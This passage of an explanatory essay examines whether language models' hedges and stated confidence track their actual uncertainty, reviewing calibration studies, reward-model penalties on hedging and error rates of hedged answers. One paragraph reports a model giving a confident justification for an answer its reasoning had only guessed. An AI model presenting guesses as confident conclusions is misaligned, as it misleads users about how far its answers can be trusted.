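In this case the hedge is informative, but its absence tells the reader almost nothing.

Expressions can also be insincere, as when a child says "ouch" to get attention. A model's hedge can fail to match its uncertainty in the same way, without the model intending anything, because training may have rewarded a modest tone. A sincere expression can also be miscalibrated. The model may lean towards the wrong date, or it may lean towards the right one but have a poor grasp of which word fits the strength of its leaning. Researchers can test this grasp separately by putting the evidence in the prompt.

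### Matching words to evidence in the prompt

In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) tested whether models use "may" appropriately. They prepared 150 short stories, such as one about a toy in a red, green or blue box. In one version, the toy is not in the red box or the green box, so it has to be in the blue one. In the other, the story rules out only the red box, so the toy may be in the blue one. The experimenters had the model choose between "may" and "has to", so its hedges were neither spontaneous nor responses to a request for its confidence.

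The eight models came from the Llama and Qwen families. The four small ones, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chose correctly 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The four with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored between 80% and 95%. Qwen2-7B got both versions of a story right in only 2.4% of pairs. Since its overall accuracy was 51.2%, it must have chosen the same word for both versions almost every time. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, got both right in 90.7% of pairs. Models were generally more accurate when the right answer was "has to", and they often failed to choose "may" when two boxes were still possible, which made them sound too sure. Li and colleagues didn't test people, but adults in an earlier experiment with similar stories scored 97% to 100%.

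A second experiment tested how models use "know", "believe" and "doubt". It used 30 stories in which one character moves an object without another knowing. For each story, the model had to choose the right verb for eight statements about where the object was and what the characters believed. The larger models chose correctly for 61% to 73% of the statements, but no model got all eight right in more than 5.6% of the stories.

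These models date from 2024, and bigger and newer ones mostly did better at "may", so the scores may be a poor guide to the best current systems. Many models still had trouble reasoning with probability words in 2026. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), only 9 of 29 models beat a random baseline. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between equivalent questions with and without negation.

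In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates as evidence, presented as the output of another system predicting, for example, a flood or a patient's cancer. They varied where the estimates peaked, from 0.05 to 0.95, and how tightly they clustered. Each model then picked one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

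Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' calibration score mostly measures ordering. It runs from 0 to 1, and is higher when a model uses stronger terms for higher values and lower when it leaves terms unused. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78, and the weakest model 0.18. GPT-5.4 also chose the same term every time it saw the same numbers, and its terms were on average only 0.08 away from the probabilities that experts assign to them. On this task, at least, a recent model used words like "likely" and "unlikely" very well.

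GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on the certainty of the prediction, and no model scored above 0.40. Stating the peak and the degree of clustering outright in the prompt didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble with choosing words rather than with the statistics. The low scores are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, though. The models kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", and the scoring formula caps a model that uses only three of the seven phrases at log 3 / log 7, or about 0.56, even with perfect ordering. The estimates also never spread very widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 to 0.07 for events with a probability near one half, so it isn't obvious that "completely uncertain" was the right description of any prediction. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead,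 GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

Even a perfect score on both tests would not show that a model's hedges express its own uncertainty. All the uncertainty is in the prompt, and a short program could average the flood estimates and look up the matching term. In Yalcin's terms, the model chooses "may" relative to the information in the story, much as a listener interprets it after "suppose". The model itself could be certain about what the story leaves open. Similarly, a translator can render "The town was probably founded in 1586" into French without having an opinion about when the town was founded.

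A model that says "has to" while two boxes remain possible is unlikely to say "may" at the right moments about the town, even if it has an uncertain state to express. Choosing the right word for the boxes is less informative, because when a user asks about the town, the prompt contains no candidate dates or estimates. The uncertainty has to come from the model and affect its wording. Testing for that means changing how confident the model is while keeping the prompt the same, and seeing whether its hedges change.

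## The view that hedges are a learned manner of speech

On the learned-manner view, a model hedges according to the genre, the topic and the social setting, not its own uncertainty. A model that has learned to hedge about obscure towns would hedge about a date in a town's history even if it gave the same date every time it was asked.

### Hedges in the training text

Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges, percentages and strengtheners (phrases like "certainly" that make a claim sound surer) in 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 scientific papers and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. The mix of phrases and the mix of percentages both varied with the kind of text. The figure 100% was especially common in news articles, which often quote people who are certain, while 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

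Ulmer and colleagues then asked six commercial models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Phrases that were common in the texts tended to be common in the answers too, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) from 0.33 to 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that about 67% to 77% of phrase pairs had the same order of frequency in the answers as in the texts. This evidence is modest because "may" is more common than "conceivably" almost everywhere, so any fluent writer of English would show some agreement. Ulmer and colleagues also couldn't check whether the models had trained on these particular texts.

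Examples used for instruction tuning may push models towards sounding sure. Ulmer and colleagues searched four instruction-tuning datasets and found more strengtheners than hedges in three of them. But their list of strengtheners included "will", "fact" and "evidence", so an ordinary sentence such as "the dough will rise" would have counted as containing one.

### The same questions in different settings

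If hedges are a matter of manner, they should change with the setting even when the question stays the same. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to the six models in nine settings. In one, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another, a citizen at an audience with a monarch. The prompt told the models to express their confidence in words or as a percentage, but not both, or to leave it out. In the neutral setting, most models followed this instruction. When addressing the monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty and often used both words and percentages. Whether models hedged mostly wrong answers or mostly right ones also depended on the setting.

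The model produced these hedges under instruction, in roles that called for a particular manner. The prompt told the citizen to make the best possible impression, and a human actor would have changed his wording too. The experiment shows that setting can change a model's hedges a great deal, but not that uncertainty has no effect on them.

Changing the language has a similar effect. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o the same 7,494 MMLU questions in five languages, with example answers that expressed certainty or uncertainty. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak ones like "I think", compared with about 4% in English. Strong expressions made up 42% in English and 80% in Mandarin. Accuracy can't explain this, because GPT-4o scored 81% in English, 77% in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, its lowest score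 of the five. The pattern instead matches linguists' findings that weak expressions are the norm in Japanese speech and strong ones are more common in Mandarin. GPT-4o may have copied some of it from the example answers, whose phrases came from crowdworkers in each language.

More recent models also vary in how tentative they are. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) examined interpersonal advice from Claude Opus 4.6 and a small Gemma 4 model in 12 languages. The advice was more tentative when the prompt told the model to act as a native speaker of a language than when the model worked in that language directly.

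The confidence a model states when asked also depends on the role it is playing. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models to estimate how many of ten science questions they could answer. The models gave higher estimates when playing an expert than when playing a layman, although they answered about equally well in both roles. They also gave lower estimates for female characters than for characters of other genders. A model asked to play a layman may reasonably estimate a layman's score, but the gender difference looks more like a stereotype from the training text.

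### What raters and reward models prefer

Human ratings also affect how a model speaks, and raters seem to dislike hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 MMLU questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023. With a plain prompt, only 5% of the answers contained expressions of confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked for such expressions, 65% of the answers included them, and expressions of confidence were more common than hedges.

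Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find out where this reluctance came from. Base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and models trained on human ratings did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities. It gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to openings that expressed certainty, and −1.86 to hedged ones.

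The data behind this reward model showed a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones. Raters may have rejected some hedged texts for other reasons, such as worse answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ruled out that explanation for reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. They tested the same reward model as Zhou and colleagues, along with four newer ones. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer with a hedge, so the penalty that Zhou and colleagues found also exists in newer reward models. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it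 over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Such a penalty makes hedges rarer, but they may still reflect uncertainty. A mild penalty would leave hedges mainly where the model's tendency to hedge was strongest. If that tendency followed uncertainty, the remaining hedges could be quite informative. The bigger problem would be the answers without hedges, which would include many that the model was unsure of. Readers tend to take unhedged answers as confident. People in Zhou and colleagues' experiments relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones.

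Raters' dislike of hedges is also a poor guide to whether hedges are useful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which hedged wording lowered readers' trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers. But readers sometimes need to trust an answer less. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong answers when none were hedged. When the experimenters hedged all the wrong answers and no others, people accepted 34% of the wrong answers, and their acceptance of correct answers did not change significantly.

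### Instruction tuning and the chat format

A chatbot's chat template marks which text in a conversation came from the user and which from the assistant. Developers usually introduce the template during instruction tuning, so comparing a base model with a chatbot mixes the effects of the tuning and the template. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated these effects by testing six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in three forms: the base model, the tuned model without the template, and the tuned model with it.

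They first measured confidence on MMLU from the probabilities each model gave the four answer letters. Across the six models, ECE averaged 0.06 for the base versions, 0.19 after tuning and 0.22 with the template added. Most of the increase therefore came from tuning. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports a similar pattern in three pairs of base and tuned models, where tuning consistently changed confidence but had little effect on accuracy.

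The template had a more striking effect when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either as the assistant's own response or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, the models were more confident when it appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The difference was 16 points when the researchers instead asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of the word "true".

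Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Its size varied widely between models. With the seven phrases, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. They also found it in arithmetic problems and in questions about common misconceptions, where the averages ranged from 8 to 20 points. GPT-5.2, tested only on MMLU, showed differences of 8 to 22 points.

The result gives some support to the learned-manner view, because the truth of an answer presumably doesn't depend on whose message contains it. But the model might have had a reason for its higher confidence. In an ordinary conversation, the model itself produced the assistant's answer, usually because it gave that answer a fairly high probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat having given an answer as a sign that they must have been confident in it. In the experiment this sign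 was misleading, because the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, including those the model would never have chosen. The average confidences for the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, instead of 100%.

The wording of the two prompts also differed slightly. For percentages, one used "your answer" and the other used "the answer", which may account for some of the gap. The study measured the confidence models stated when asked for it, so it doesn't show that models hedge less often when they answer a question themselves.

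### Whether a model's words mean anything

Some philosophers go further and hold that a model's "probably" has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She takes it for the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita said something false, because she meant the animal. They argue that modal words like "might" also depend on context, and hence on intentions. If nothing settles whose information "might" is about, "It might date from 1586" makes no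 definite claim. They extend the argument to all words, since a speaker has to be following the conventions of some particular language. The intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has the right one if her thought about the animal leads her to speak.

To support the second premise, they argue that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, and that the model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. The numbers are the same only when they enter the network. Later layers combine them with information from the surrounding words, so the model's activations for "bat" differ between the two texts. The encoding of single tokens doesn't settle whether such activations amount to a thought about an animal.

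Other philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the first premise, or think models can satisfy it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that words can refer through their history of use. In their example, a woman who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved a famous theorem. When she repeats the claim, she is wrong, but she is still talking about Peano. They suggest that a model's words might refer in the same way, but don't claim to have a decisive argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the woman must at least intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

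*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also argues that a model's words can have meaning through public practice, and suggests that communicative intentions are only one route to meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes from how concepts relate to each other. They think a model's internal states capture some of these relations and cause its output, which gives the output a kind of intended meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that these relations alone fit too many interpretations. The rules for "and", for instance, also describe an electrical switch that turns on only when both inputs are on.

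The dispute does not settle whether hedges are evidence of a model's uncertainty. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's "probably" is not testimony, and the report view fails for models. But a meaningless sign can still be evidence, as a cough is evidence of illness. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn truths from a model's output by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. A word can also have meaning without revealing anything about the doubts of whoever produced it, as when a translator translates a historian's "probably".

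### Learned words that respond to uncertainty

A model's hedges could reflect its uncertainty even though it learned them from people, so the learned-manner view goes too far if it rules this out. People also learn their hedges from other people. Similarly, English speakers learn to say "ouch" and French speakers learn to say "aïe", but pain triggers both.

Human hedges also vary with things other than doubt. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found a gap in confidence between men and women, though their accuracy was comparable in most conditions. Japanese speakers hedge more than German speakers, but a Japanese speaker may still hedge more when she is unsure than when she is sure. Listeners can adjust to such habits. In Rathi and colleagues' study, bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation.

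During pretraining, a model could learn to connect hedges with its own uncertainty. Suppose historians disagree about when a town was founded. Writers who know this tend to hedge, and a model that has read several of them may assign some probability to each date. The model would predict such texts better if it were more likely to write "probably" when it had assigned probability to several dates. Its hedge would then be a learned habit, but one that its uncertainty triggers.

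Zhou and colleagues' results show some sign of a connection between hedging and uncertainty. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, and answers with hedges 32%. But these figures combine nine models and many subjects. Two of the smaller models used more hedges than strengtheners. If those models also made more mistakes, hedged answers would have been wrong more often overall, even if no model's hedges reflected its own uncertainty.

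### Separating manner from uncertainty

Two comparisons would separate the explanations. The first changes the topic or tone while the model's uncertainty stays the same. For example, a friend and a monarch might each ask when the town was founded, and the researchers would check that the model's repeated answers agree equally often in both settings. The second changes the uncertainty and keeps everything else fixed, as in the earlier example of two equally obscure towns, where the model's dates vary across repeated answers for only one.

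The table gives invented rates of hedging for three kinds of model.

| What influences the hedges | Friend, same date every time | Friend, dates vary | Monarch, same date every time | Monarch, dates vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manner only | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Uncertainty only | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Both | 10% | 40% | 50% | 80% |

The third model's hedges respond to uncertainty, but a reader who ignores the setting could easily misread them. When talking to the monarch, the model hedges 50% of the time on a date that is the same in every answer, which is more often than it hedges on a varying date when talking to the friend (40%). The hedges would be much more informative to someone who sees only conversations with the friend.

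The experiments with roles and languages come close to the first comparison, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar uncertainty. A model playing a layman might get as many questions right as before but vary its answers more. Researchers would need to measure sampling consistency again in each role and language.

The second comparison has a different weakness, which is that no two towns are exactly alike, and the model might hedge about one because of something in its name. Researchers could avoid this by training two copies of a model on documents about the same fictional town. The documents for the first copy would always give the date as 1586, while those for the second would give several different dates, and neither set would contain hedges. The researchers could then ask both copies an identically worded question. If the second copy hedged more, neither the topic nor the tone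 could explain the difference.

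## The view that a hedge is judged by its track record

On the track-record view, readers should judge a language model's hedges by whether its hedged answers, when checked, have been wrong more often than its other answers. People trust a thermometer on the same basis, because its past readings have matched the temperature, even though it can't introspect. If the model's hedged answers have been wrong more often, then "It was probably founded in 1586" is a reason to look the date up, whatever led the model to write "probably".

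On this view, hedges are judged against whether the claim is true, so a model that hedges in the right places for reasons nobody understands has a good record, even if its hedges don't match its internal confidence.

A model's track record of hedging applies only to the way it was prompted and the kind of question it was asked. Hedges that were reliable under those conditions may be unreliable with a different prompt or kind of question, and the record is not evidence about another model's hedges.

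### Requested confidence since 2022

Much of the record concerns the confidence that models state when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this record back to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues and Lin and colleagues showed that models could state well-calibrated confidence when suitably prompted. In 2023, Tian and colleagues got good calibration by simply asking models trained on human ratings, while Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models.

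The best models have since improved a good deal. ConfidenceBench consists of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some need spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic, some are about a particular word in a well-known book, and some are practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models give an answer and a probability that it is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

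Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. One volunteer is a weak basis for comparing models with people, but all three scores are far better than guessing. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, at 0.367.

A model's Brier score also improves when it gets more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have given it a score of 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence varied with its correctness. But it could have gained some of that advantage just by distinguishing types of question, such as arithmetic and questions about kiosks.

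### Whether reasoning improves calibration

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the models' stated confidence more reliable. They compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with versions trained on reasoning text from a stronger model, and with versions also trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The table gives results for three related models with 32 billion parameters. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

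| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (instruction-tuned) | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 5.3% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning text) | 65.7% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 7.3% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-32B (reinforcement learning added) | 51.3% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 6.8% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Training on reasoning text cut the ECE in mathematics by two thirds, but mostly because the model got better at mathematics. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 0.85 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, so the gap shrank because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. The third model is more impressive. It was less accurate than the second, but its average confidence was only about 0.70, and its AUROC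 was much higher.

None of this helped on SimpleQA. The two reasoning models were no better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and they left far fewer questions unanswered: 76 and 63 across SimpleQA and a similar test, compared with 2,492 for the instruction-tuned model. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had a lower ECE on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3 (0.32 against 0.52), but it was also more accurate. A question about when a town was founded is closer to SimpleQA than to a mathematics competition, so the gains in mathematics are a poor guide to such questions.

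Results for newer models are also mixed. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on logic problems before and after attempting them. The confidence it stated afterwards was a worse guide to which problems it had solved, with ECE rising from 0.34 to 0.47 and AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.70.

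Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared models' hedges with their stated confidence scores and token probabilities. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and told them to give a confidence score and to hedge in words. Another model then rated how uncertain the wording sounded. On average, the hedges did better than both other measures, by roughly 10% on calibration (ECE) and on separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). Reasoning models were better calibrated than others and had somewhat higher AUROC.

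That is the reverse of the earlier result for GPT-5-mini, whose wording was much worse than its stated numbers at separating right answers from wrong ones. The prompt may explain the difference, because GPT-5-mini had received only the question. Hedges can therefore have a good record when a model is instructed to hedge, even if its spontaneous hedges have a poor one. Part of the good record also arose because small models often ignored the instructions, and the rating model scored those botched answers, many of which were wrong, as uncertain.

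### The accuracy that goes with each phrase

A reader needs to know how often a model is right when it uses a particular phrase. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) calculated this for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models, which they had told to express confidence in words. If a model was right in 80% of the answers where it wrote "fairly certain", the phrase got a value of 0.8 for that model, regardless of how people understand it.

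They tested the values on seven sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to medicine and case law. When the values came from other questions in the same set, they predicted accuracy with an average ECE of 0.08. When the values came from a different set, the ECE was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for confidence the models stated as a number.

The low ECE within a single set is limited evidence that the hedges reflect uncertainty, because the ECE would also be low if every phrase went with the same accuracy. This was nearly the case. The values of different phrases tended to be close together, and they rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the set, with an average correlation of 0.76.

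The order of the phrases by error rate also changed from set to set. "Fairly certain" could go with fewer errors than "likely" in medicine but more in law. The average rank correlation between sets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Chance explains some reshuffling when a model has used a phrase only ten times, the minimum for inclusion, but the average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues required a hundred uses. More accurate models kept a steadier order, although GPT-4o reached only 0.28. A reader who has learned how often a model is right when it says "probably" about history would have to learn this again for medicine.

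### Spontaneous hedges and errors

Most hedges that users see are unprompted. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, compiled a record of such hedges for five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. Their prompt asked for accurate, concise answers and did not mention uncertainty.

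Each of the 142 factual questions had a clear version, such as which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and an underspecified version that left out the subject but had the same correct answer, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered 98% of the clear questions. They asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 34% of the underspecified ones. They answered the rest, and about 518 of those 1,169 answers (44%) were wrong.

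Two raters labeled answers with "I think" or "might" as hedged and answers with "definitely" as assertive. They put everything else in a middle category, including plain statements and answers with "likely" or "generally". Some of the answers counted as unhedged in the study therefore contained a weak hedge.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. They hedged more than twice as often when they were wrong, but about three quarters of their wrong answers had no hedge. The AUROC was 0.56.

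That figure is low largely because hedges were rare. With only two categories, hedged and unhedged, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates for wrong and right answers, which here comes to 0.57. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, it would have been only 0.62. Models differ a lot in how often they hedge. Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5%. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that, on another task, a Qwen model wrote no hedge in 67% of its answers and a Llama model in 29%.

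The underspecified questions are a useful test because a model that names a tribe when the question doesn't make clear which chief the user means is guessing. When the models answered, their error rate was 52% on these questions, compared with 39% on clear ones. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to underspecified questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They hedged 16.4% of their right answers to underspecified questions, twice the 8.2% for clear ones. Only 27 of 471 answers included a note that something was missing or a statement of what the model had assumed.

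These results are slightly less bad than they sound. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer a third of the time, and a request for clarification is a clear sign that the model can't answer. The error rates exclude those replies, so they cover only the cases where the model answered. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedging, and models that reason at length might do better.

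### How much a hedge should change a reader's mind

A hedge was about 2.2 times as common on wrong answers (24.7%) as on right ones (11.1%). This likelihood ratio shows how much a reader should adjust the odds that a hedged answer is wrong. For an unhedged answer, the ratio is 75.3 / 88.9, or about 0.85.

The reader starts with the odds of error before looking at the wording. With 44.3% of answers wrong, these are 0.443 / 0.557, or about 0.796. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

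Hedged: 0.796 × 2.225 ≈ 1.77, which is a 64% chance of error

Unhedged: 0.796 × 0.847 ≈ 0.67, which is a 40% chance of error

Hedged answers are 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong than answers overall, while unhedged answers are only four points less likely. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would check about 200 of the 1,169 and find 128 of the 518 errors, compared with about 89 if they checked 200 at random. The hedges are therefore worth acting on, but a reader who relied on them alone would miss most of the errors.

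The same hedge implies a different chance of error when it comes from a more accurate model. If a model were wrong only 10% of the time and hedged at the same rates, a hedged answer would have about a 20% chance of being wrong. A reader needs to know roughly how often the model is wrong to learn much from a hedge.

The ratio also depends on the type of question. It was about 2.7 (22.3 / 8.2) for the clear questions and about 1.7 (27.3 / 16.4) for the underspecified ones, where the models guessed more. The hedges were therefore less informative for the underspecified questions.

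### Frontier models in 2026

Sadi and colleagues tested no closed models, and tests of the strongest systems have tended to measure refusals or confidence stated on request rather than spontaneous hedges. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and required a confidence score from 0 to 100. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers a score of at least 90. Its scores averaged 98.5, but 83% of its answers were right.

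Claude Fable 5 did better. If a score below 90 counts as a hedge, then with only the relevant documents, Fable 5 hedged on 8 of its 13 wrong answers and 18 of its 110 right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. The error rate was 11% overall, 31% for hedged answers, and 5% for the rest, so here the absence of a hedge was informative too.

Thirteen errors are very few, and they came from repeated attempts at the same questions. Sánchez's grading program also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When the models had to search through irrelevant documents too, 72% of the wrong answers from all six came with a score of at least 80, but provisional corrections to the grading lowered the share to about 50%.

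Developers' own reports contain some evidence about missing hedges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a review of about one and a half million episodes from the model's training. The clearest problem was that the model tended to give confident final answers that its written reasoning did not support. In one episode, on a cube-folding puzzle, it wrote in its reasoning that it would "go with B", then gave the user a geometrical explanation of why B was correct. Most such cases involved mathematics. Staff and outside users who tried early versions also complained of overconfident claims. Neither the review nor the complaints give error rates for hedged and unhedged answers, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

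Refusals are easier to count than hedges, and the counts show that some models have not become more cautious at the limits of their knowledge as they have learned more. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer. Anthropic found that Opus 5's accuracy on the public part of the test was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but 15th for declining to answer instead of answering wrongly.

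Caution is also easy to overrate, because a model can avoid false answers by declining most questions, without distinguishing those it can answer correctly from those it can't. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate of false answers, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many questions correctly, so it presumably declines nearly all of them.

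### A good record from hedging by topic

The main objection to the track-record view is that hedges can have a good record in a similar way. For example, the model described earlier, which writes "probably" about small towns but never about capital cities, might answer 100 questions of each kind.

| Topic | Answers | Hedged | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Small towns | 100 | 100 | 40 |

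Hedged answers are wrong 40% of the time and unhedged ones 5%. The model hedges 40 of its 45 wrong answers and 60 of its 155 right ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 and the AUROC is 0.75. This record is far better than those of the five real models. But the hedges don't help a reader tell which of the 100 answers about towns are wrong.

Someone who holds the track-record view can accept all this and still call the hedges useful. A wall display of the month's average temperature is no use to a local, but it helps a visitor who doesn't know the climate. Many chatbot users are like the visitor. They may not know that a town is obscure, or that models do badly on obscure towns, so they can learn from the word "probably" that the answer may be wrong.

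However, the device fails on an unusually cold day in July. A model that hedges by topic likewise fails on a small town it knows well or a famous city whose date it has wrong. If such cases are rare, they barely affect the overall record, so a model can have a good record and still mislead anyone who asks about one of them.

If a model's hedges have a good record and nobody knows why, the record supports trust only in cases much like those already tested. People trust a thermometer at untested temperatures partly because they understand how it works. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a record can quickly stop being a good guide, since phrases changed their order from one set of questions to the next. Knowing when a record will carry over therefore requires knowing what produces the hedges, which proponents of the track-record view had hoped to ignore.

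### Comparing hedges within a topic

The natural remedy is to compare hedged and unhedged answers on the same topic. Suppose another model hedges 50 of its 100 answers about small towns. If 30 of the hedged answers and 10 of the unhedged ones are wrong, its hedges help even a reader who knows that small towns are a hard topic. If 20 are wrong in each group, the hedges don't help that reader. Calculating AUROC separately for each topic serves the same purpose, because a model can't raise it by hedging more on hard topics than on easy ones.

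Tao and colleagues did this for the subjects in MMLU-Pro, using the instructed hedges. The average AUROC was over 10% higher for mathematics, physics, biology and health than for law, philosophy, history and psychology, so the hedges did worst in the subjects that depend most on recalling facts. But a subject is still a coarse grouping. History includes both famous and obscure battles, and a model could do fairly well by hedging about the obscure ones.

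Researchers can narrow the groups by matching towns on population or on how often web pages mention them. The narrowest group is a single question put to several models. If the models that hedge are wrong more often than those that don't, the topic can't explain the difference, because they all answered the same question. Some models may hedge more and be less accurate overall, so the comparison has to allow for that.

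Sadi and colleagues' statistical analysis comes close to this. After adjusting for differences in how often particular questions and models attract hedges, it found that the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high on a wrong answer as on a right one (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93). Zhou and colleagues' earlier comparison of hedged and strengthened answers did not include this adjustment. Sadi and colleagues' result suggests that spontaneous hedges contain a little information about whether an answer is right, beyond what the topic provides.

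The underspecified questions left out the chief's name, which made errors more common. It also made hedges more common, at least on right answers, so some of the link between hedges and errors could come from the form of the question, which any reader can see. Even on the clear questions, the models hedged more when they were wrong than when they were right, so the form of the question doesn't explain the whole link. But this comparison mixes easy questions with hard ones. An analysis of the clear questions alone that also adjusted for question and model would be more convincing.

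A model that passed such a test might still be relying on a cue like a town's name instead of its own uncertainty. On the track-record view, that wouldn't matter as long as the hedges kept working on new questions.

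## What could count as a model's credence

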